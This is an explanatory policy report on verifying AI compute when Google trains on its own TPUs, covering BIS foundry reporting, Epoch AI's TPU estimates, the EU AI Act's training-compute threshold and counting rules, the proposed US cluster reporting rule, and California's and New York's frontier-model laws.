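BIS was trying to stop Chinese-backed front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting an AI chip into parts with low transistor counts and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Its rule affects much more than AI chips, because designers with Chinese parent companies can't become approved or authorized. Morales (2026) writes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had reportedly paused these shipments within days of the rule's release, and that the new controls threaten chips for smartphones, televisions and cars.

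BIS now has more control over chip designers it distrusts. Nothing changed for Google's TPU, the largest in-house chip program in the United States, and BIS has no more information about it than before.

### What a factory knows about a chip nobody sells

Even when Google keeps a TPU for itself, TSMC has usually sold it to Broadcom first. If BIS extended the quarterly reports to approved designers, it would learn how many of each model TSMC had sold. It could also compare that figure with other suppliers' records. TSMC knows how many wafers it processed and how many working dies it got from each, while the memory makers know how many stacks they shipped for the TPU. If each TPU needed eight stacks and the memory makers shipped eight million, that would be enough for at most one million TPUs, and BIS would need an explanation if TSMC reported a much higher or lower figure.

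To hide 100,000 new TPUs from such a check, Google would have to leave them out of its own accounts, and TSMC, Broadcom and a memory maker would have to do the same.

The records would be harder to interpret than those for an Nvidia chip. Broadcom makes custom accelerators for several customers, so BIS would need to know which Broadcom product codes were TPUs. To find out how many TPUs Google used itself, BIS would also have to subtract those Google had sold and ask how it divided the rest between its own work and its cloud customers.

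### Counting TPUs without the factory's records

The research group Epoch AI has tried to count TPUs from public information, which gives some idea of what a government would gain from the factory's figures. Google doesn't publish its TPU volumes. Epoch AI therefore estimates them from money:

number of TPUs = Google's spending on TPUs at Broadcom ÷ average price per TPU

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year and has said that roughly 65 to 70 percent of such revenue comes from custom accelerators, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion from them that year. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is about $12 billion, based partly on analysts' estimates of Google's share.

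Epoch estimates the price by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing for Broadcom's profit margin, which it puts at around 60 percent of the price. It estimates that an Ironwood chip costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make and that Google pays $9,800 to $14,700, with a median of $12,000. One research firm's estimate was $8,000.

The mix of chip models matters even more. At Epoch's median prices, $12 billion would buy one million Ironwoods or 2.9 million v6e chips. Epoch's figures for the mix rely heavily on conversations with experts. Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and a 90 percent interval, so it expects the true number to fall outside that range one time in ten.

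Epoch AI found that Google held more of the world's AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated that Google controlled about 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs, around a quarter of the world total, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the newsletter Ben's Bites.

Google has released no total to compare with the 3.8 million, but Nvidia and Amazon have released figures for some of their chips. For Nvidia, a similar method based on revenue gave 4.3 million Hopper chips up to October 2025, against the company's 4 million, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, about 15 percent below the company's 3 million. Epoch was much less accurate on Amazon's in-house Trainium2. Its January 2026 estimate of 2.5 million was about 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed in February.

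Epoch based the Amazon figure mainly on evidence about data centers, so the error doesn't directly test its method for TPUs. The TPU estimate is probably more accurate than the Amazon one and less accurate than the Nvidia ones, since Broadcom publishes its revenue but nobody publishes TPU prices or the mix of TPU models. An error of several hundred thousand chips would not be surprising. TSMC could give BIS a much more precise number from its order books.

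Epoch's method also depends on Google continuing to pay a listed company that reports its AI revenue separately. Amazon owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU. If Google took over more of Broadcom's work, or placed orders through MediaTek, Epoch could infer less from Broadcom's revenue, but TSMC would still know how many chips it had made.

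Neither Epoch AI nor TSMC can count the TPUs in service. Epoch estimates how many Broadcom has produced, including some that Google hasn't installed yet, and its *AI Chip Sales* makes no explicit deduction for retired chips. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes separate estimates of the computing power that Google DeepMind and other developers use, whoever owns the chips.

### A registry that starts at the factory

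Under the international registry described in the 2024 report on computing power, chip producers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer. The report also raised the idea of giving each chip a unique identifier. If registration started at the factory, the packager could number each finished accelerator and record its model, designer and first owner in the registry. Later owners would report when they sold or scrapped the accelerator.

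The registry entry for a TPU that Google kept might not change for years after Broadcom delivered the chip. The registry would still give a government a total of Google's TPUs based on reports from Google's suppliers, but it wouldn't show where the TPUs were unless Google also had to report moving them.

BIS could achieve part of this without serial numbers by ending the reporting exemption for approved designers. Neither scheme would cover the millions of TPUs Google already has. Google would have to declare those itself, although BIS could compare the declaration with TSMC's past orders.

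Companies could reasonably object that production figures are trade secrets. A competitor that knew how many TPUs Google had ordered for next quarter could guess when it would have the capacity to train a larger model, and a supplier could use the figures in price negotiations. But a registry needs only the quantity, model and owner, so the design can remain secret, and foundries already report quantities to BIS for smaller designers. Officials could also ask for the figures only after delivery. These points answer the objection well if a single agency keeps the registry under confidentiality rules, but less well if the registry is international and officials from rival governments might see the entries.

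The reporting burden looks like a smaller problem, at least for quarterly totals. BIS placed the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and it expected the new reports and applications to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which seems optimistic for any that include a 21-question vetting form, but even ten times as much work would be trivial for TSMC. Tracking individual chips for their whole lives would be more expensive. Google must already keep some inventory of its machines to repair them, so much of the extra expense would come from putting different companies' records into a common format.

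TSMC is under Taiwanese jurisdiction, and its customers in other countries may not want it to share their order books with the US government. The United States can still demand information, as the foundry due diligence rule shows, because TSMC needs to ship its chips lawfully under US export rules. That gives BIS a way to collect TPU totals without a treaty.

US law would be a weaker basis for an international registry. BIS has changed the due diligence rule twice in 2026, and other governments would have little reason to rely on records that the US government could stop collecting or refuse to share. They would want Taiwan to require the reports under its own law. Taiwan could do so, but it isn't a member of the United Nations and China opposes its participation in most international bodies, so the registry's founders would need to find another way to include it.

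## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and how a training run on TPUs is counted

A government could learn from TSMC's order books how many TPUs Google has, but not what Google does with them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the company that develops a model to work out how much arithmetic went into training it, wherever the chips are. If Google trains a Gemini model in Iowa and offers it to customers in Germany, the Act covers the model, even though BIS would not have learned about the chips through any export rule.

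The relevant chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chess program doesn't count, however much compute it took to train. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is the model's provider. The guidelines aren't binding on providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

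### What follows above 10^25 FLOP

The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that only the most capable models could cause. The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Google can secure its own data centers, whereas a developer that rents computing capacity has to rely partly on its cloud company.

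The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies set chips aside for a large training run before it starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute beforehand. A notification can therefore arrive months before the model is finished. If the estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must keep tracking the total. The Commission treats the provider's later fine-tuning and updates as part of the same model, so a model can pass the threshold after its release.

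In the notification, the Commission asks only for the total training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, recommend that it also ask for the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the expected utilization and basic facts about the model's design. Officials could then redo the calculation themselves.

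A provider can argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced despite the compute used to train it. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the provider.

### What the AI Office can demand since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce these duties for their first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet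 had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine could exceed $12 billion. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model ask for its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including anything the provider's own employees can reach. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and a breach looks likely, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

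Access to the machines that run Gemini for users might not include the logs of its training run, so the AI Office would probably have to get those through a request for information. When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has its own record of what was rented, but Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act gives the Commission any authority to obtain cloud companies' data. For now, the office has to put its questions to the provider, whether that is Google or one of Google's cloud customers.

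Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This channel may matter more for Google than for a developer that rents compute, because Google's employees are almost the only people who could contradict its account of a training run.

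It is less clear how many answers the office can check. It has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

### Two ways to count

Under the Commission's guidelines a provider may use any method of estimation, and the annex describes two. The hardware-based method is the same multiplication that an outsider would use:

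C = N × L × H × U

Training compute (C) is the number of chips (N) multiplied by the running time (L), the peak rate per chip (H) and the utilization (U). The Commission allows for "GPUs or other hardware units", so the formula applies to TPUs unchanged. If a provider uses several kinds of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak rates. If the number of chips changes during the run, it calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

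The architecture-based method starts from the model. For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the formula is approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations each parameter needs for each token. Producing an output takes two, because the model multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

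Many recent models, including the Gemini 2.5 family, use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. Erben and colleagues advise counting only the parameters that are active for a given token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its training compute tenfold.

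The methods can give similar results when a developer publishes its inputs, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained this dense model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, they would need about 68 days to reach the lower figure, a plausible length for a run of that size.

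Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates from every provider so that officials can look for discrepancies. The Commission did not adopt this in its guidelines, though it would have been especially useful for checking an integrated developer such as Google. Google would still supply both figures, but to understate its compute undetected, it would have to alter both the machine records and the description of the model so that they still matched. The check is limited because the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses.

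### Which compute belongs in the total

The Act counts "cumulative" compute. The Commission interprets this to mean that, as a general rule, a provider should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and fine-tuning, in which the developer trains it further on more selective material. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did.

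The compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes compute used to generate data that the developer discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

Leaving out the compute used to generate training data can greatly understate the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a model generates 100 samples of equal length and is then trained on ten of them, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. A provider that applied the 6 × P × D formula to the training text alone would report only 60 of the 260 units. Reinforcement learning can be undercounted in a similar way, because a model may attempt a mathematics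 problem many times before the developer updates it once.

A developer that runs its own chips can more easily give an honest count of the compute used to generate training data. When Google generates data by running Gemini on its own TPUs, it can look up how long the chips ran. A developer that generates data with another company's model over the internet doesn't have access to the hardware, so it can't use the hardware-based method for that part of the total. It would need to know the model's size, which the owner may well keep secret.

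The Commission leaves out several other kinds of compute:

- tests that don't improve the model, such as safety evaluations
- research experiments whose only contribution is what the staff learned from them
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns, a technique called distillation
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning
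- repeated calculations that a developer makes only to save memory.

Whether compute counts as research or training depends a good deal on the developer's own account. The compute for a three-week experiment at Google would count toward the threshold if Google kept the resulting weights, but not if it kept only the findings. A cloud company's bill would show the same chip-hours in both cases, so it would be little help in telling them apart.

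The hardware method can overcount when a developer repeats calculations. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. In the extreme case, this adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, and the hardware method gives a total one third too high if the utilization figure includes that extra work.

The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP could have used between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25. Providers must also document their assumptions, which the AI Office can question later.

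### A run on one Ironwood pod

Google can connect up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in a single pod, its name for a group of TPUs that share a fast network. At the chip's 8-bit peak rate and 40 percent utilization, the pod performs:

9,216 × 4.614 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.70 × 10^19 FLOP/s

Dividing 10^25 by this rate gives about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. With 16-bit numbers the chips run half as fast, so the pod needs about 13.6 days.

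Unlike TPP, the Commission's measure counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length. Training a given model on given data therefore counts as the same amount of compute at either precision, but an outsider who knows only the size of the cluster and the length of the run has to guess which precision's rate applies.

An outsider also has to guess the utilization, which Erben and colleagues say usually ranges from 20 to 60 percent for language models. With both utilization and precision unknown, one Ironwood pod could take anywhere from 4.5 to 27 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

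Large training runs usually last two to four months. Over 90 days, one pod would perform between 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP (16-bit, 20 percent) and 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP (8-bit, 60 percent). The lower figure is more than three times the EU threshold, so if Google says it trained a flagship model for three months on a full pod, the AI Office doesn't need the logs to know that the Act's extra duties apply.

The range matters much more for a smaller model whose total may be close to the threshold, and Google's lighter Gemini models are the most likely to be in this position. Google trained some of these by distillation, so the compute used to train the parent model doesn't count. An outsider estimating the total would have to know how the models relate to each other as well as how long the chips ran.

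The table compares who would have each input for Google and for a developer that rents Nvidia chips.

| Input | Google on its own TPUs | Developer on rented Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate per chip | Public, from Google | Public, from Nvidia |
| Number of chips | Google | Developer and cloud company |
| Running time | Google | Developer and cloud company |
| Precision | Google | Developer |
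| Utilization | Google | Developer; cloud company may have partial data |
| Parameters and training tokens | Google | Developer |

The chip's peak rate is the only input that anyone can look up, whether a developer uses its own chips or rents them. When a developer rents, the cloud provider also knows the number of chips and the running time. A developer such as Meta that trains on Nvidia chips in its own data centers is closer to Google's position, because Nvidia knows how many chips it sold to Meta but not how many Meta used to train a particular model.

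The same distinction applies to TPUs that other companies use. If Anthropic trains a Claude model on TPUs it rents from Google Cloud, Anthropic is the provider and has to report the compute, while Google has the rental records. If Meta leases TPUs from Crux AI, Crux AI would have those records. When a company buys TPUs and trains on them itself, Google knows how many it supplied but has no billing records of their use.

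### What Google has disclosed about Gemini

Google has publicly disclosed much less about Gemini than Meta did about Llama. The Gemini 1.0 technical report (2023) says Google trained Ultra, the largest version, on a large fleet of TPU v4 chips in several data centers. The Gemini 2.5 report (2025) says Google used multiple 8,960-chip pods of a newer chip, the TPU v5p, but does not give the total number of chips, the length of the main training run, or the number of parameters and training tokens for its large models. The Gemini 3 Pro model card (November 2025) names TPUs as the hardware but also gives no total for the compute.

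Google's reference to "multiple" pods is consistent with very different amounts of training compute. A TPU v5p has a 16-bit peak of 4.59 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, two pods running for 60 days would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and eight pods running for 120 days would perform about 1.4 × 10^26, eight times as much.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It combined guesses about the hardware with a comparison between Ultra's benchmark scores and those of models whose compute was better known. Neither method is very reliable. An error in the assumed number of chips would cause a proportional error in the hardware estimate, and if Google had found a more efficient way to train, the benchmark comparison would overestimate the compute. The estimate is good evidence that Ultra passed 10^25 FLOP, since it would have to be five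 times too high for that to be false, but it would be poor evidence in a dispute over whether Google had used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and reported only 4 × 10^25.

The AI Office can get much better information than the public. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider's technical documentation to include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it. The energy figure allows a rough check on the reported FLOP, because a given kind of chip can do only so much arithmetic per unit of electricity, but the electric utility couldn't confirm the energy figure for a single model.

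Google has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as have Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Soares. Meta has not. The code is voluntary. Its transparency chapter commits signatories to record their training compute and how they measured it on a standard form, keep the form up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. On compute, the code adds little to what the Act requires beyond a common format and an explicit account of the method.

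The main benefit of signing the code is a more predictable relationship with the regulator. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, while other providers must show compliance by other means and may receive more requests for information. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that Google complies with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that only formal European standards can create one and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

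### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is generally understood to be only a rough marker of when a model becomes dangerous. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and critics of the threshold have many reasons to say that the proxy is getting worse.

Better data and training methods let a new model match an older one with a fraction of the compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Capabilities also depend less on pre-training than they did when the EU drafted the Act. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning with a modest amount of compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. A model can also do better by working on a question for longer, but the threshold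 doesn't count that compute because it is used after training.

Compute also predicts a model's average performance better than its performance on any one task. This is a problem for a law about risk, because a regulator may be most worried about one particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Even a reliable measure of ability wouldn't be enough to determine how much harm a model could do, because that also depends on who can use it and how well society can defend itself.

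Another gap is that a small model can get much of its ability from a large parent model, yet its official total need not include the compute used to train the parent. This exclusion has a practical purpose, since a developer might otherwise have to add the same training run to the totals of a dozen models. But it means two models with the same reported compute can differ considerably in what they can do.

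Defenders of the threshold compare it with the other measures a regulator could use. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they don't exist until there is a model to test. A developer has to plan its compute before training starts, which gives officials some warning. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a written exemption. There is also good evidence that compute and ability are generally related. Erben and colleagues point to 231 language models, among which those with larger training runs tended to predict the next token better.

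They conclude that compute works best for picking out perhaps the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention. The Act allows for mistakes in either direction. A provider can argue that its model doesn't deserve the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact warrant it. Used this way, the threshold only has to identify most of the models that experts should examine, without measuring their risk, and it still seems better than the alternatives for that purpose.

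The current threshold of 10^25 FLOP is harder to defend than the method. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26 FLOP because the current one catches many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed the threshold on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which gives the AI Office very little to plan with. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

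The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes the compute threshold as an initial one that should change with the technology, and the Commission can amend it without new legislation. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 in the 27 July 2026 text reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

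Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the level that California and New York use, would give the AI Office fewer models to examine but make it more dependent on Google's own figures. A three-month run on one Ironwood pod passes 10^25 FLOP on any reasonable assumptions. Whether it passes 10^26 depends on precision and utilization. At 40 percent utilization, the run would use about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP with 8-bit training and about 6.6 × 10^25 with 16-bit training. An outsider can't look up either the precision or the utilization. For a developer on rented chips, the cloud company could at least confirm the number of chips and the running time, if the AI Office had the power to ask.

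## US reporting duties, from the 2023 executive order to California and New York

A government can tie a reporting duty to a model or to a cluster. A model trigger applies when a company trains, or plans to train, a model that takes more than a set amount of compute. A cluster trigger applies when a company has enough connected chips to train such a model, whatever it uses them for. The US government briefly tried both triggers, while the EU AI Act, California and New York use only the model trigger.

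### Executive Order 14110 and the rule BIS proposed

President Biden signed *EO 14110* on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, public health or the economy). These companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests (organized attempts to find its flaws). The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power.

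Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also covered clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, if the machines were in a single data center and linked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as likely developers. In September it proposed regular reports in a Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company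 would have had 30 days to answer them. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

BIS expected the rule to affect zero to 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The rule was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President collect information from industry for national defense. The Act allows subpoenas, sworn testimony, and inspections of records and premises, so officials could in principle have entered a Google data center and counted the TPUs. Companies that failed to report would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

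President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never issued a final rule. But the inspection power came from the Act, so a later president could order a similar survey as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### What a company that owns its chips would have reported

At Ironwood's 8-bit peak rate, a cluster would have reached the proposed threshold at about 21,700 chips:

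10^20 ÷ (4.614 × 10^15) ≈ 21,700

That is a little more than two full pods. BIS didn't specify a bit length, and at 16 bits the number of chips would double. At 16 bits, it would have taken about 101,000 Nvidia H100s, the chips Meta used for Llama 3.1.

A single Ironwood pod would have been too small to report. Yet at 40 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, it could train a model past 10^26 FLOP in about 68 days. Google could therefore have had to report a model but not the cluster that trained it. A fixed cluster threshold also covers more clusters as chips improve. If the TPU 8t really has three times Ironwood's speed at the same precision, about 7,200 of them would be enough to reach the threshold.

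BIS dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, and raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Without the first change, Google could have split a large cluster between buildings to avoid reporting it. BIS also counted machines connected "transitively", so if A is linked to B and B to C, all three are in the same cluster. A network like Google's Virgo could then have turned several sites into one reportable cluster. But the regulation itself referred to "data center networking", and Google might have argued that a cable between two cities didn't qualify.

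If the rule had survived, BIS would have received these reports about TPUs in 2026:

| Arrangement | Who reports the cluster | Who reports the training run |
|---|---|---|
| Google trains on TPUs in its own data center | Google | Google |
| Anthropic rents TPUs in Google's data center | Google | Anthropic |
| Meta trains on TPUs it has bought | Meta | Meta |
| Meta leases TPUs that Crux AI runs | Crux AI | Meta |

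When a laboratory rents a cluster, BIS could compare the two companies' reports. When Google trains on its own TPUs, both reports come from Google. The same is true of Meta if it buys TPUs and runs them itself, so for this purpose it matters more who operates the chips than who designs them. (A tenant with a long lease on a whole cluster might also have counted as having "acquired" it, which would have given BIS two reports on the same machines.)

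A cluster report from Google would still have been useful. BIS could have compared the capacity Google reported at an address with the electricity supplied there, or sent an inspector. If Google had reported all its large clusters, BIS could also have checked the total against the number of TPUs that TSMC had made. Export rules don't provide that total. The report would have left out smaller clusters, but those matter less for frontier training.

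The proposal itself had gaps. Every topic BIS had to ask about concerned models. BIS could have asked about other things, but the list left out a cluster's location and total computing power, which the order specifically required. The proposed duty also applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which fits a new cluster better than one Google had run for years, though BIS's commentary suggests that it meant to include existing clusters too.

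One reasonable objection to a cluster duty is that a list of the country's largest AI clusters would be valuable to a spy or a saboteur. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive". Another is that owning a cluster is weak evidence of doing anything dangerous with it. But a regulator can check a building far more easily than a training log, and this seems a strong reason to require both kinds of report from a developer that doesn't rent its computing power from a cloud provider.

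### The duties in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

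Both states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither legislature specified whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, as it generally does in the EU, so a model's total could be lower under state law than under EU rules. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates (Alphabet's revenue is about 800 times that).

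| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Same |
| Filed with the state | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
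| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In the safety framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The report on a new model includes its release date, languages and intended uses, and a summary of the risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets but must keep the full text for five years.

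Neither California nor New York requires a developer to publish or file its training compute. Google has to work out whether a Gemini model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but, unlike in the EU, it doesn't have to tell anyone the figure.

Neither state requires information about chips, clusters or data centers. The only hardware provision in SB 53 is a plan for CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers, which depends on future funding. New York's disclosure statement covers the company's names, its offices in the state, its largest owners and its contacts. However, the New York office that administers the law can add reporting requirements by regulation if they would promote safety and transparency. It could probably require developers to report how much compute they used to train a model and which cluster they trained it on.

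By 2024, Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework, which is much like the document California now requires. Google also publishes model cards for Gemini, and California accepts a model card as the report on a new model if it contains the required information. The Gemini 3 Pro card names TPUs as the hardware, a detail SB 53 doesn't require. Google's summaries of risks from internal use go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

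### What a state could check for itself

Suppose Google trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but treated it as if it had used 9 × 10^25. Google would not have filed a figure for the state to dispute. An outside estimate would be too imprecise to show which figure was right, and there would be no bill to request from a cloud company. If the TPUs were in Iowa, the permits and electricity records would be there too. California's attorney general could sue and demand the logs in court, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

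Google would gain little by hiding the size of a model it was about to sell, since it already publishes most of what the states require. A model that it used only internally is more worrying. Developers must publish a report when they make a model available to others, so for an internal model the state would normally receive only the confidential summary. If a laboratory trained such a model on rented chips, the cloud company would at least know that a customer had used thousands of accelerators for months. If Google trained it on its own TPUs, perhaps nobody outside the company would know that the model existed.

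Integration matters much less if the falsehood is about risk. For example, a developer might leave an alarming test result out of its summary. A cloud company doesn't normally see its customers' safety tests, so the state would be no more likely to discover the omission if the developer rented its chips.

In both situations the state depends heavily on employees. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

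But SB 53's covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who schedules jobs on a TPU cluster would know best how much compute a model took, but may well not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation, and SB 53 leaves that protection intact. It is less clear how far California law would protect an engineer in Iowa. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

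The penalties are also small for a company of Google's size. Alphabet takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds. Bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine, but only if somebody discovered the violation.

California may yet make its threshold easier to check. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering, among other factors, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The 10^26 threshold is hard for outsiders to verify when a company trains on its own chips. A definition that also took account of the clusters a company owns would be easier to verify.

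### Audits, Congress and the future of the state laws

The original version of SB 53 would have given California another source of evidence by requiring independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed the requirement in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An auditor with access to Google's training logs could have partly made up for the lack of an outside cloud company.

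The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would bring audits back. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department and be audited annually. The largest, those with revenue above $5 billion that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization and let it see unredacted records at any time. Google would almost certainly be in that group.

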